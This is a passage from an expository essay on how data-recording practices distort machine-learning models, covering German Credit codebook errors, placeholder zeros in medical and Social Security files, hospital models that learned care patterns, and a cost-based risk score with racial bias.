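One field combines sex with marital status. The 1994 codebook gives each code to a single sex, but the corrected one does not:

| Code | 1994 label | Corrected label | Borrowers | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A91 | Male, divorced or separated | Male, divorced or separated | 50 | 20 |
| A92 | Female, divorced, separated or married | Female non-single, or male single | 310 | 109 |
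| A93 | Male, single | Male, married or widowed | 548 | 146 |
| A94 | Male, married or widowed | Female, single | 92 | 25 |

A researcher who follows the 1994 labels counts 690 men and 310 women. But the group labeled as women includes an unknown number of single men, and all 92 single women are counted as men. Those 92 are the only borrowers who can be identified as women from the file. According to Grömping's entry, widows don't clearly belong to any code.

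By the 1994 labels, 35% of the women's loans and 28% of the men's were bad. A fairness study might try to reduce the effect of that 7-point gap on a model's decisions, but either women or men could actually have had the higher rate of bad loans. If all 109 bad loans under A92 went to women and all 201 good ones to men, 67% of women's loans and 21% of men's were bad. If the reverse is true, 9% of women's loans and 39% of men's were bad. Both extremes are unlikely, but the file doesn't rule them out.

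The shared code probably made sense to the bank. According to Universität Hamburg's *Variablenübersicht des Datensatzes "Kreditscoring zur Klassifikation von Kreditnehmern"*, a German list of the variables, the codes are points that reflect the judgment of experienced loan officers. If so, single men and non-single women share a code because the officers rated them about equally, and single women received the top score, 4. The points also explain why the corrected codes for property run from nothing up to real estate. Later users read the codes as descriptions of the borrowers, though the codes partly recorded the bank's opinion of them.

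### Telephones and guest workers

Even correctly labelled fields can mislead someone who doesn't know the period. The telephone field records whether borrowers had a landline in their own name. According to the Hamburg list, 41.57% of good loans and 37.67% of bad ones went to borrowers who did. In the early 1970s many West German households had no telephone, so a landline suggested some money and a settled address. Today it might suggest only that the customer is old. A wife whose telephone was in her husband's name would presumably have counted as having none.

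The German name of the foreign-worker field is *gastarb*, short for *Gastarbeiter*, or guest worker. Historisches Lexikon Bayerns' *Gastarbeiter (guest workers)* explains that this was the popular word for workers West Germany had recruited abroad since the mid-1950s. Official statistics used broader terms, such as "foreigners". The bank's field may therefore have left out a foreign doctor or shopkeeper, and the word alone does not justify reading it as nationality or immigration status.

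The Hamburg percentages also imply that only 37 of the 1,000 borrowers were guest workers. They held 33 of the 700 good loans (4.71%) and 4 of the 300 bad ones (1.33%). Guest workers had a better repayment record than the other borrowers, but clerks may have approved only the safest who applied.

### Why accuracy survives

A model never reads the codebook. Suppose its only feature is the foreign-worker field, and let x be 1 for code A201 and 0 for A202. The best fit to the file is

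risk = 10.8% + 19.9% × x

An analyst who learns that the labels are reversed can define a new feature, z = 1 − x, which is 1 for guest workers. The same model then becomes

risk = 30.7% − 19.9% × z

Both versions of the model give every borrower the same score, so their accuracy and AUC are identical. But the feature's coefficient changes sign, which reverses the explanation. An analyst using the 1994 labels would report that being a foreign worker nearly triples the risk of a bad loan, but with the correct labels, foreign workers in this sample have about a third of the other borrowers' risk.

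Fabris and colleagues say that the reversed code doesn't affect numerical results, but they advise against using the 1994 version to study how models explain their decisions. Their claim about numerical results depends on treating each code only as a name. A simple model that treats codes as quantities also uses their order, so if an analyst ranked credit histories from best to worst by the 1994 labels, the model would be given the wrong order. Correcting the labels can't fix the sex field, because it puts two kinds of people under one code.

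The errors would also matter if someone used the model on new applicants. A clerk following the 1994 codebook would enter A14 for a person without a checking account. The model would then treat that person like the customers with at least 200 marks in their accounts, of whom 12% had bad loans, instead of the customers without accounts, of whom 49% did. A held-out test could not reveal this, because only the new rows would follow the mistaken codebook.

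That last example is hypothetical. German Credit is a teaching and research dataset, and no lender is known to have used it to score real customers. Rereading a codebook can prove that a field does not mean what its users think, but researchers would need a deployed model's decisions and the applicants' later outcomes to find out how many people it misjudged.

### How the old labels stayed in use

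Fabris and colleagues use the German case to illustrate *documentation debt*, the problems that build up when people use data that nobody has properly described. They borrow the idea from software, where programmers who hurry leave problems for later. They divide a research field's debt into opacity, where a dataset's own documentation is poor, and sparsity, where good information exists but doesn't reach the people who need it. German Credit's documentation in English was opaque until 2019, and since then the problem has mostly been sparsity.

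Software still passes on many of these errors. AIF360, a widely used toolkit for measuring and reducing bias, loads German Credit with sex as a default protected attribute (a trait on which a model should not discriminate) and men as the privileged group. It then drops the original status field, so users who rely on the defaults never see the codes from which sex was derived. The R package fairml also turns the joint field into a gender field in its *German Credit Data*. Another public copy, OpenML's *credit-g* (2014), replaces the codes with the 1994 labels, so A201 appears only as "yes" for foreign worker and readers have no code to look up.

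The copies also contradict each other. The first borrower in the file is 67 years old and has a loan listed at 1,169 marks. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, the copy named *german credit* lists this person as "male: single", while *german credit from r* lists them as "Female". Under the corrected codes, the borrower is a married or widowed man.

An early survey of the field helped to make the practice look normal. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) split the joint field into marital status and sex, and reported that all studies treated sex as the protected attribute. Work published in 2026, seven years after the correction, continues to do so:

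- Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, use German Credit as the opening example of a framework for weighing a lender's profit against fairness to applicants. They derive gender from the status field. The paper appeared at FAccT, a leading conference on fairness in computing.
- *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) treats both sex and foreign worker as protected. If it follows the 1994 labels, its "foreign" group consists of the borrowers who were not guest workers.
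- *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) uses gender from the dataset to study whether credit models are consistent in their explanations.
- Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, ask how much rejected applicants would have to change to win approval. On this dataset they compare "Male Single" with "Female / Non-Single". By the corrected codes, borrowers with the old "male: single" label are married or widowed.

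The damage is clearest when a paper draws a conclusion about society. *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation* (2026) reports a model with an accuracy of 0.8 and a gender fairness score of 0.94 on German Credit. It suggests that financial traits are spread more evenly across demographic groups than the factors that predict income. The accuracy figure is still valid, but the comparison of men and women has no basis because the women can't be identified from the file.

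The errors do not affect every recent paper that uses the data. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) takes its data from AIF360 but groups borrowers by age, which the bank recorded in years. A method that works on any two groups of borrowers also still works if the groups are mislabeled, so the errors matter less for papers that only test an algorithm than for those that interpret the result.

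The dataset has also kept its reputation for clarity since the correction. Elstner and Potthast (2026), in *Representation Fidelity*, chose it partly because its features have "a clear encoding", and used its records to generate 30,000 artificial self-descriptions by loan applicants. They discuss the age of the data and the extra bad loans as drawbacks, but not the coding errors. If they used the old labels, some of these texts may describe customers with a clean record at the bank as having critical accounts.

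*Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial remedy by collecting 44 datasets, with notes on their contents and software to load them. The paper notes that the popular toolkits include only a few datasets as illustrations. Researchers also have a reason to keep using the familiar ones, because a new method is easier to compare with older methods on the same data. A correction in a separate entry does little to change that habit, and changing the toolkits' defaults would probably do more.

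### Zeros in a diabetes file and blanks in a death register

Placeholder values cause similar misreadings. The diabetes dataset in which Hua and Pei found disguised missing values describes 768 women of Pima heritage (the Pima are a Native American people in Arizona). It lists a blood pressure of 0 for 35 of them and a body mass index of 0 for 11, which is impossible in a living person. Insulin is 0 for 374 women, almost half. Excluding these zeros raises average insulin from about 80 to about 156. Hospital records of pneumonia patients also contain such zeros.

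An analyst can't delete every zero, because 0 is a valid number of pregnancies. Zeros in the insulin column need more care than zeros in the blood pressure column, since a very low insulin reading is at least conceivable. Here too, the analyst has to read the numbers alongside some account of how the researchers collected them.

In February 2025 people made a comparable mistake with a government file, with no model involved. Elon Musk, then leading a US government cost-cutting effort, suggested that Social Security was paying people aged 150. The agency's master file did list huge numbers of people with impossible ages and no date of death. Musk and others took the missing date to mean that these people were alive, and then assumed that they were collecting benefits.

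The agency's inspector general had already examined such records in a 2023 audit, *Numberholders Age 100 or Older Who Did Not Have Death Information on the Numident*. The Numident, the file of everyone who has ever had a Social Security number, held 18.9 million people born in 1920 or earlier without a date of death. Only about 44,000 of them were receiving payments, which is plausible given that roughly 86,000 Americans were aged 100 or over. The auditors thought most of the others had died decades ago, before electronic death reporting.

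The auditors still wanted the agency to fill in the dates, because other organizations rely on its death data to catch fraud. The agency estimated that this would cost up to $9.7 million and declined, because almost none of the records led to a payment. The blanks did little harm when the agency used the file to pay benefits, but they misled outsiders who used it as a list of the living.

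## What hospital prediction models learned from the way care was recorded

To find out whether a model relies on a quirk of the records, researchers have to look inside it, or train several models on different parts of the records and compare how well they predict. Hospital data suit this work because a doctor can often tell when a learned pattern contradicts medical knowledge.

### The asthma rule

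In the mid-1990s a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues reanalysed one of the project's datasets in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. It covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died, and has 46 features for each, such as age, blood pressure and chest X-ray findings. According to *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025), the records came from 78 hospitals in 23 states and date from July 1987 to December 1988, before the project began.

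One of the project's programs produced readable rules, including one that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of death than other patients. The pattern was real, because asthmatics usually got intensive care, and it worked so well that they died less often than average. None of the 46 features records that care. A hospital that trusted the rule would have sent asthmatics home without the care that had kept them alive, and some could have died.

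The project's most accurate models were neural networks, whose many layers of weights are hard to interpret. On one dataset a network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a single weight. The team still chose logistic regression for use on patients. According to Caruana and colleagues, the team could have repaired the asthma problem in the networks, but worried that they had learned other rules nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received aggressive care, and a network could then have recommended sending them home. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but people could see its weight and change it.

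Nobody found the asthma rule inside a neural network. The researchers reasonably assumed it was there because a simpler program had learned it from the same data. There is also more than one account of why the asthmatics survived. According to an interview with Caruana in the North Carolina Medical Journal, people with asthma were more likely both to seek care as soon as they noticed symptoms and to get good care once they did.

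If asthmatics did well because they came in early, then an asthmatic who comes in early may really be at lower risk, but if intensive care saved them, sending them home is dangerous. The 46 features can't separate the two explanations. The file also covers only people in hospital, so it has no outcomes for patients treated at home, which the model was supposed to recommend for some patients. Newer data can have a similar gap. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025) uses MIMIC-IV, a public dataset from a Boston hospital, in which death at discharge is unknown for emergency patients whom the hospital didn't admit.

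### Reading and editing one term

Caruana and colleagues used a kind of model that is nearly as easy to read as logistic regression but more flexible. A generalized additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆)

Here p is the predicted chance of death, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. The constant β₀ sets the baseline. Each function f takes one feature, such as age, and returns the points to add or subtract. In logistic regression every f has to be a straight line, but here it can bend or jump. Because the terms are added together, a graph of f₁ shows everything the model does with feature 1.

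The paper's full model also has terms for pairs of features, such as age and cancer, each viewable as a heat map. It uses 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, for a total of 56 terms. Its AUC on 4,352 held-out patients was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, a popular method much harder to read. On these data, at least, the researchers lost no accuracy by choosing a readable model.

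The asthma term shows how an edit works. Lengerich and colleagues fitted additive models to the same records, and a history of asthma lowered the predicted odds of death by about 20%. A patient without asthma whose points total −2.20 has a predicted 10% chance of death. Cutting the odds by 20% subtracts 0.22 points, so an otherwise identical patient with asthma scores −2.42, or about 8.2%.

A doctor who knows about the intensive care can set the asthma term to zero, and both patients then get a predicted risk of 10%. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so removing one doesn't push the predictions up or down overall. The doctor can also redraw the term so that asthma adds risk. Setting it to +0.4 points gives the asthmatic patient a predicted risk of about 14%, and +1.0 gives about 23%. Doctors know from medicine that asthma should add risk, but they can't work out how much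 from the old records, which contain too little about asthmatics who went without intensive care. The edited model would probably score slightly worse on the held-out patients, because the asthmatics among them had received the same intensive care.

Deleting the asthma column and retraining the model is a less reliable repair. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing features from the model changes the graphs of related features. Wheezing, another of the 46 features, could take over some of asthma's apparent benefit.

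The graphs also showed suspicious patterns that the 1990s team had missed, though not what caused them. A history of chest pain and chronic lung disease each lowered the predicted risk. Lengerich and colleagues put the reductions in the odds at more than 30% for chest pain and 18% for lung disease. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care, but they say that someone would have to investigate this before editing the model's terms for these conditions.

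Reading every graph is practical with 56 terms. The same paper describes a second model, trained on 195,901 patients to predict 30-day readmission, that has more than 4,000 terms. For that model, the researchers looked only at the terms that mattered most for three individual patients. This check could easily miss a harmful term that affected few people.

### The heart rates that nobody wrote down

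The strangest graph in the pneumonia model was for heart rate. The model predicted high risk for very slow hearts (10 to 30 beats a minute) and very fast ones (125 to 200), but it predicted the same risk for all rates from 40 to 120. When the researchers checked the data, they found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range and that about 91% of patients, nearly 13,000 people, had their heart rate recorded as 0.

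A recorded heart rate of 0 meant "not measured or assumed normal". Apparently the people who compiled the records treated every rate between 40 and 120 as normal and entered 0. This made sense for a file meant to list what was wrong with each patient, but it erased the difference between a resting pulse of 60 and one of 115, and between a normal pulse and one that nobody took.

The model handled the zeros well on the old data because most patients coded 0 did have normal hearts. It would have trouble at a hospital that records every pulse. The model makes its curves from decision trees, which sort patients by whether a value is above or below a cut-off. A pulse of 72 is above any cut-off that separates 0 from the slow heart rates, so the model would give a new patient with that pulse the score of the nearest recorded rates, around 40 or 120, instead of the score it learned from the 91%. Caruana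 and colleagues say it isn't clear what risk the model should predict in a range with no data.

Blood urea nitrogen (BUN), a measure of waste in the blood that rises when the kidneys fail, has a milder version of the problem. Most patients again have a recorded BUN of 0, and the model gives them a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors don't usually order the test for people who look healthy, so the zeros are a case of informative missingness. But the file also contains real low readings, and the model rates values below 30 as low risk, so it would still give healthy patients sensible scores at a hospital that tested everyone.

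### When the order predicts better than the result

If untested patients tend to be healthy, the decision to order a test could be informative whatever the result. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured this for 272 laboratory tests at two large Boston hospitals. They used the records of all 669,452 patients seen in the year starting in July 2005 and tried to predict who would be alive three years after that year ended.

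The first analysis ignored the test results and used only whether a patient had had a given test, along with age, sex and race. For 233 of the 272 tests (86%), whether the test had been ordered was statistically significantly linked to survival. Patients who had any of 211 of these tests were more likely to die. The other 22 included cholesterol tests and others typical of routine check-ups, and patients who had them were more likely to live, since they tended to be well enough to come in for a check-up.

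Next they compared the result of a test with its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the patient's previous test of the same kind. For 174 tests, the result or the timing improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. The timing was the better predictor for 118 of them (68%). For readmission within 30 days, it was the better predictor for 56 of 70 tests.

The white blood cell count, which doctors use to look for infection among other things, gives the clearest picture:

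| Result | When the test took place | Alive three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 am | 85.4% |
| Too low | 4 pm | 93.0% |
| Too high | 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Normal | Less than a day after the last one | 78.9% |
| Too low | At least a year after the last one | 97.4% |
| Too high | At least a year after the last one | 95.3% |

Patients with a normal blood count at 4 am did worse than patients with an abnormal one at 4 pm, because people who have blood drawn at 4 am are usually ill enough to be in hospital.

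Kervezee, Dashti and colleagues (2024), in *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, point out that hospitals typically take blood samples in the early morning as a matter of routine, so an early test may show only that the patient was staying on a ward, not that a doctor was worried. Agniel and colleagues checked this and found that the type of care explained some, but not all, of the link between the hour of a test and survival. Part of the effect may be biological, because some substances in the blood rise and fall over the day.

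The models in this study were deliberately crude. Each used one type of test and left out diagnoses, medicines and smoking, so the 68% doesn't mean that timing would predict better than results in a full model. Results and timing also carried different information, since a model with both did better than a model with either alone for 127 of the 210 tests with enough repeat measurements. The outcome data also came from administrative records. The hospitals identified deaths mainly by matching patients to the Social Security Administration's Death Master File, so a wrong birth date could leave a dead patient recorded as alive.

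### Sicker patients have longer files

The amount of data in a file is informative too. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics in New York and counted the days in the previous year on which each had a laboratory result or a medication order. To measure health independently of file length, they used the rating that anaesthetists give each patient before a procedure, from 1 for a healthy person to 4 for someone whose disease constantly threatens their life. The anaesthetist examines the patient and can also ask relatives or other doctors.

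After adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis, type of procedure and other factors, patients in class 4 had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as those in class 1, and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders. A quarter of all patients had no laboratory results for the year.

Developers often drop patients with little recorded data because they are hard to model. Work by Rusanov and colleagues suggests that this disproportionately removes healthy people, so the model learns from a sicker population than the one it may later be used on. Keeping everyone avoids that problem but lets the model use the length of a patient's record as a measure of illness.

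The readmission model that Caruana and colleagues built also reflected how care was given and recorded. Its most predictive terms counted recent hospital visits. More inpatient stays meant a higher risk of readmission, but 100 to 200 outpatient visits in a year meant a lower one, because many of these patients were coming in once or twice a week for dialysis. The readmission label also counted birth at the hospital as an earlier stay, so a newborn who fell ill and returned within 30 days of going home was recorded as a readmission.

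### Risk that drops at a round number

Doctors often start a treatment when a measurement passes a memorable number, which can distort the pattern of outcomes in the data even when every measurement is correct. Suppose the risk of death without treatment rises steadily with the level of some substance in the blood, from 10% at 3.0 to 22% at 6.0. Doctors treat everyone above 3.5, and the treatment halves the risk. The death rate then falls from 12% just below 3.5 to 6% just above it, and at 6.0 it is 11%, still lower than the 11.6% at 3.4. A model trained on these hypothetical patients would rank someone at 6.0 as safer than someone at 3.4. A hospital that used it to decide whom to treat first would choose the patient at 3.4, even though the patient at 6.0 has a higher risk without treatment.

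Lengerich and colleagues searched for such marks automatically. They fitted additive models and tested every step in every curve to see whether a sudden jump fitted the data better than a smooth slope. They also looked for humps, where risk peaks at an intermediate value and then falls as the measurement gets worse. A dip is usually not suspicious, since most measurements have a healthy range in the middle. In their simulations, jumps appeared when doctors followed a threshold strictly and humps when they followed it loosely.

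The pneumonia records contain both. Risk jumps as systolic blood pressure falls below 80 and declines when creatinine, another sign of failing kidneys, goes above 5 milligrams per decilitre. The researchers then examined three successive versions of MIMIC, which together cover about three decades of intensive care at the Boston hospital. In all three, patients whose blood sodium was above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145, although 155 is much further from the healthy range.

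The newest version, with 76,540 hospital stays, also records treatments. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes to patients with sodium above 150, the level at which risk started to fall. Risk was highest for creatinine between 3 and 5 and then dropped, while the use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 and again at 6. This is better evidence than there is for the asthma rule, because the suspected treatment is recorded and its use increases near the point where the risk changes.

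This still doesn't prove that the treatment caused the drop. Some people with very high creatinine may have been on dialysis for years, so a reading of 8 is usual for them rather than a sign of a new emergency. Sparse data can also produce false jumps, although the researchers refitted their models on 100 resampled versions of the data to guard against this. Others have explained similar curves by biology. *Acinetobacter baumannii complex-caused bloodstream infection in ICU during a 12-year period*, a study of severe infections, also found that high BUN seemed protective, and notes that BUN depends on nutrition and bleeding as well as the kidneys. Lengerich and colleagues accept that only prospective studies, which follow new patients over time, could settle the cause.

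Some signs of treatment habits in the data faded as practice changed. A steep rise in risk with blood urea nitrogen (BUN) shrank between the oldest and newest MIMIC data, and jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 became smoother, although one at 80 remained. The creatinine hump became more pronounced. A model trained on the oldest data would therefore reflect the treatment habits of that time, even when used in a hospital that had since dropped some of them and strengthened others.

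### Delphi-2M and the missing hospital files

Newer models use whole medical histories, so nobody can inspect them one curve at a time. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) built one called Delphi-2M, described in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, to predict a person's next diagnosis and how soon it will come. It bases this on their earlier diagnoses, much as a chatbot predicts the next piece of a text from what came before. The researchers trained it on data from 402,799 volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and it covers more than 1,000 diseases.

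UK Biobank assembled these histories from the volunteers' own reports, family doctors, hospitals, and the registers of cancers and deaths. Not every source was available for every person and period. If someone's hospital records are missing, so are all the diagnoses that only hospitals make, and the history looks like that of a person who never had those diagnoses.

Delphi-2M learned this pattern. For example, hospitals made 93% of the recorded diagnoses of septicaemia, a dangerous infection of the blood. The model predicted septicaemia at 8 times the rate in people who had any other hospital record as in people who had none. For diseases found only in hospital records, the average difference was about tenfold.

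Missing files could produce an eightfold difference by themselves. Suppose two groups had the same number of septicaemia cases, but one group's records were complete and the other's lacked all hospital data, showing only the 7% of cases that another source picked up. The first group would appear to have about 14 times as much septicaemia.

The way UK Biobank assembled its data probably doesn't explain all the links the model learned between diseases. People who have been in hospital tend to be sicker than people who haven't, and some diseases lead to others that the same hospital department diagnoses. Shmatko and colleagues acknowledge this, but conclude that some of the links are artefacts of how the data was assembled. They also grouped diseases by the source that supplied most of their records and used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. Diseases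 from the same source had more influence on each other's predictions, as one would expect if the model had partly learned which sources held records on a person.

The researchers found that the way the data were collected also affected the recorded death rates. UK Biobank recruited people mostly between the ages of 40 and 70, and only living people can volunteer, so the data contain no deaths before recruitment. Recorded mortality then jumps from zero on the day people join. Shmatko and colleagues warn that analysts could wrongly attribute the jump to whatever the study measured that day, such as body mass index.

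Delphi-2M had an average AUC of 0.67 when tested without retraining on 1.9 million people in Denmark, compared with 0.69 on later British records. This is good evidence that much of what the model learned about the order of diseases holds in another country. It is little evidence that the predicted rates are the right size, because the AUC measures only how well the model ranks people by risk.

### How much of a prediction comes from testing patterns?

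In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (November 2026), Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues tried to measure this. They trained a transformer on about 2.8 million laboratory measurements from 3,905 patients with multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer at a Munich hospital. Using 10 to 30 days of blood tests, the model predicts which of 162 complications will newly appear in a patient's records within about two years.

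The researchers took several steps to keep doctors' suspicions out of the inputs. They used only 39 routine measurements, which mostly come in fixed panels, so a sodium reading usually means a doctor ordered the whole panel, not that anyone was worried about sodium. The researchers also averaged repeat tests from the same day. More than half of all values were missing, and a separate model filled them all in, so the main model's inputs didn't show which tests a patient had actually had. The inputs still showed how many days had tests and how far apart those days were.

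They then measured what that remaining information was worth:

| Model or test | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.734 |
| Only the number of measurements and the time they span | 0.649 |
| Full model with the measurements swapped around | 0.57 |
| Guessing | 0.5 |

Surprisingly, the model in the second row gets almost two thirds of the way from guessing to the full model's performance without receiving any blood values. Frequent testing and bad results tend to occur in the same patients, and a model could learn about their illness from either, so this doesn't mean that two thirds of the full model's performance comes from testing patterns.

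The third row helps to separate the two. The researchers fed the trained model values under the wrong names, such as a sodium reading in place of a liver enzyme, without changing the amount or timing of testing. If the model had relied mainly on amount and timing, its AUC should have stayed near 0.649, but it fell to 0.57. Lübberstedt and colleagues conclude that the predictions depend on the values themselves. The test supports that conclusion, although scrambled values could also mislead a model that does use timing.

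The researchers also considered that doctors may order tests because they already suspect a complication, in which case the model would be predicting a diagnosis already under way. When they excluded complications recorded within 90 days of the blood tests, the model predicted deaths equally well, but its AUC for bacterial infections fell by 0.062. Some of the signal for infections therefore came from tests taken shortly before the diagnosis, although excluding early cases also removes many patients who get infections repeatedly.

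In a side experiment, they retrained the model without filling in missing values. Its typical AUC hardly changed in Munich, but it fell by 0.021 on MIMIC-IV and by 0.015 on an American myeloma registry. One possible reason is that the pattern of missing values was a good predictor in Munich but a poor one elsewhere. Another is that the filled-in values were more useful where the data differed from Munich's.

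The full model also performed worse on MIMIC-IV than in Munich, and the size of the drop varied by diagnosis. Its AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.69 for kidney disease and from 0.75 to 0.56 for fungal infections. Lübberstedt and colleagues point to differences in how German and American hospitals code diagnoses, including payment rules that encourage them to record some conditions and not others. They add that it's impossible to tell from the diagnosis codes alone how much of the drop is due to coding and how much to real differences between the patients.

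### When these patterns are useful clinical signals

Many researchers would not call any of this an error. Agniel and colleagues argue that analysts lose valuable information if they treat the timing of tests as noise. An order at 4 am reflects a doctor's experience and a look at the patient, and the file may not record that judgment anywhere else. Lübberstedt and colleagues likewise call the timing part of the signal. The success of the crude models supports this view, since it shows that a doctor's worry predicts death.

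As with the bank's guarantors, they are right when the task is to forecast what will happen if current habits continue. A hospital that wants to know how many of its current patients will need a bed next month should use the timing of their tests, whether the signal comes from the patients' blood or from their doctors' decisions. Agniel and colleagues suggest that researchers who work with insurance claims, which often lack test results, could also guess which results were abnormal from how soon the doctor repeated the test.

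The argument fails when the model is meant to guide the decision that produced the signal. Suppose a doctor uses it to decide whether a patient needs a white cell count. The patient has no such test on file, and the model has learned that people without one tend to live, so it predicts a low risk. The doctor skips the test, and the file still looks like a healthy person's. The asthma rule fails for the same reason.

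If a model raises an alert because a doctor ordered three tests overnight, that doctor learns nothing new from it. The alert may still be useful to someone else, such as a night team responsible for 200 patients they have never met. The AUC alone can't distinguish these uses, because the model ranks the patients equally well in both.

The signal also depends on routines that a hospital can change without considering the model. If managers decide that every inpatient should have blood taken at 4 am, the hour of the test no longer distinguishes the sickest patients from the rest. Agniel and colleagues accept that a model like theirs might work only at the two hospitals they studied, and that its users would have to keep updating it.

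Delphi-2M's missing hospital records are harder to defend as a clinical signal than a doctor's decision to order a test, because a missing link between two databases involves no judgment about the patient. Shmatko and colleagues suggest that health planners could use such models to project future illness in a region. If the region's hospital records were missing from the inputs, the model would tend to predict too little septicaemia there, and planners might provide too few beds.

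Lengerich and colleagues propose treating a hump in a risk curve as a hint about where care could improve, which doesn't require trusting the curve as a prediction. If patients with a creatinine of 4 die more often than patients with a creatinine of 8, and the second group gets far more dialysis, perhaps some of the first group should get it too. A clinical trial could test that, whereas a model trained to copy the curve would only rank the patients at 8 as safer.

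## Deployed health risk scores checked against independent measures of illness

Looking inside a model can show that it has learned a hospital's habits, but not how many patients it misjudges. To find that out, researchers need a score that hospitals use and an independent outcome, meaning a measure of illness that the recording policy did not produce. They then check whether patients with the same score are equally ill. This comparison measures how large the score's error is for a stated purpose.

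### A score that predicted spending

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known study of this kind. It examined a commercial score that American health systems use to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people a year.

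The researchers worked with one large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and it asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Cost was a proxy label for the patient's need for care. The algorithm did not use race, although some medical formulas do.

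The sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, all insured. To measure illness without using spending, the researchers counted each patient's active chronic conditions in the electronic health record for the year the score was meant to forecast. They also used test results for blood pressure, diabetes, cholesterol, kidney function and anaemia.

For an outcome Y and a score R, the score is equally accurate for both groups if

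E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

In words, Black and White patients with the same score have the same average outcome. This was roughly true when Y was cost, but not when it was illness:

| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

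At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients. Test results also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure and cholesterol, and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

The scores diverged from illness because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. They spent $1,801 less a year when patients had the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less when patients had the same specific conditions. A smaller share of the money for Black patients went to surgery and specialists, and a larger share went to emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons, including transport, work and child care, distrust of the health system, and doctors' attitudes, but they can't separate these with their data.

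Black patients were much sicker than White patients, with an average of 1.90 chronic conditions against 1.20, but their scores were only slightly higher. Their care also cost more on average, at $8,442 a year against $7,540, so comparing average costs and scores alone would not have revealed the problem.

### From 17.7% to 46.5%, and what retraining achieved

Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. The researchers ran a simulation to estimate what the share would be if the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. They compared a White patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the next two patients were equally ill, which raised the Black share to 46.5%.

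That figure is not a forecast of what a better model would do, because the simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which a real model would have to predict. The simulation also only replaced White patients with Black patients, so a very ill White patient below the cut-off never got a place.

Retraining gives a more realistic picture. The researchers trained three new models on two thirds of the data, each with a different label, and tested them on the remaining third. The table shows how much of each outcome the 3% of patients with the highest scores accounted for:

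| Label | All costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting the label it was trained on, but the choice of label nearly doubled the Black share. The model trained on chronic conditions was worse than the total-cost model at finding patients with high total costs, but almost as good at finding those with avoidable costs, which care-management programmes mainly try to prevent.

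Doctors did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if those with the most predicted chronic conditions had been chosen.

### The maker's reply and the case for cost

After finishing these analyses, the researchers contacted the algorithm's maker, which repeated them on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country and confirmed the result. By the company's measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

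This evidence still concerns only one product, which outsiders examined in detail at one academic centre. The company's check covers far more people but excludes those who are uninsured or on public insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues argue that the product is typical, and cite an actuarial report that judged ten widely used tools by how well they predicted cost. Similar errors are therefore likely elsewhere, but their size would depend on how unequal access to care is among each hospital's patients.

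Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of cost reasonable, because the programme was partly meant to save money. An insurer that used the score to plan next year's budget would have had good forecasts for both groups. The people running the programme need to know how much each patient would benefit from extra help, and illness is an imperfect label for that too. Health systems assume that the sickest benefit most, but a patient with several untreatable diseases might gain less from an extra nurse than someone with badly controlled diabetes.

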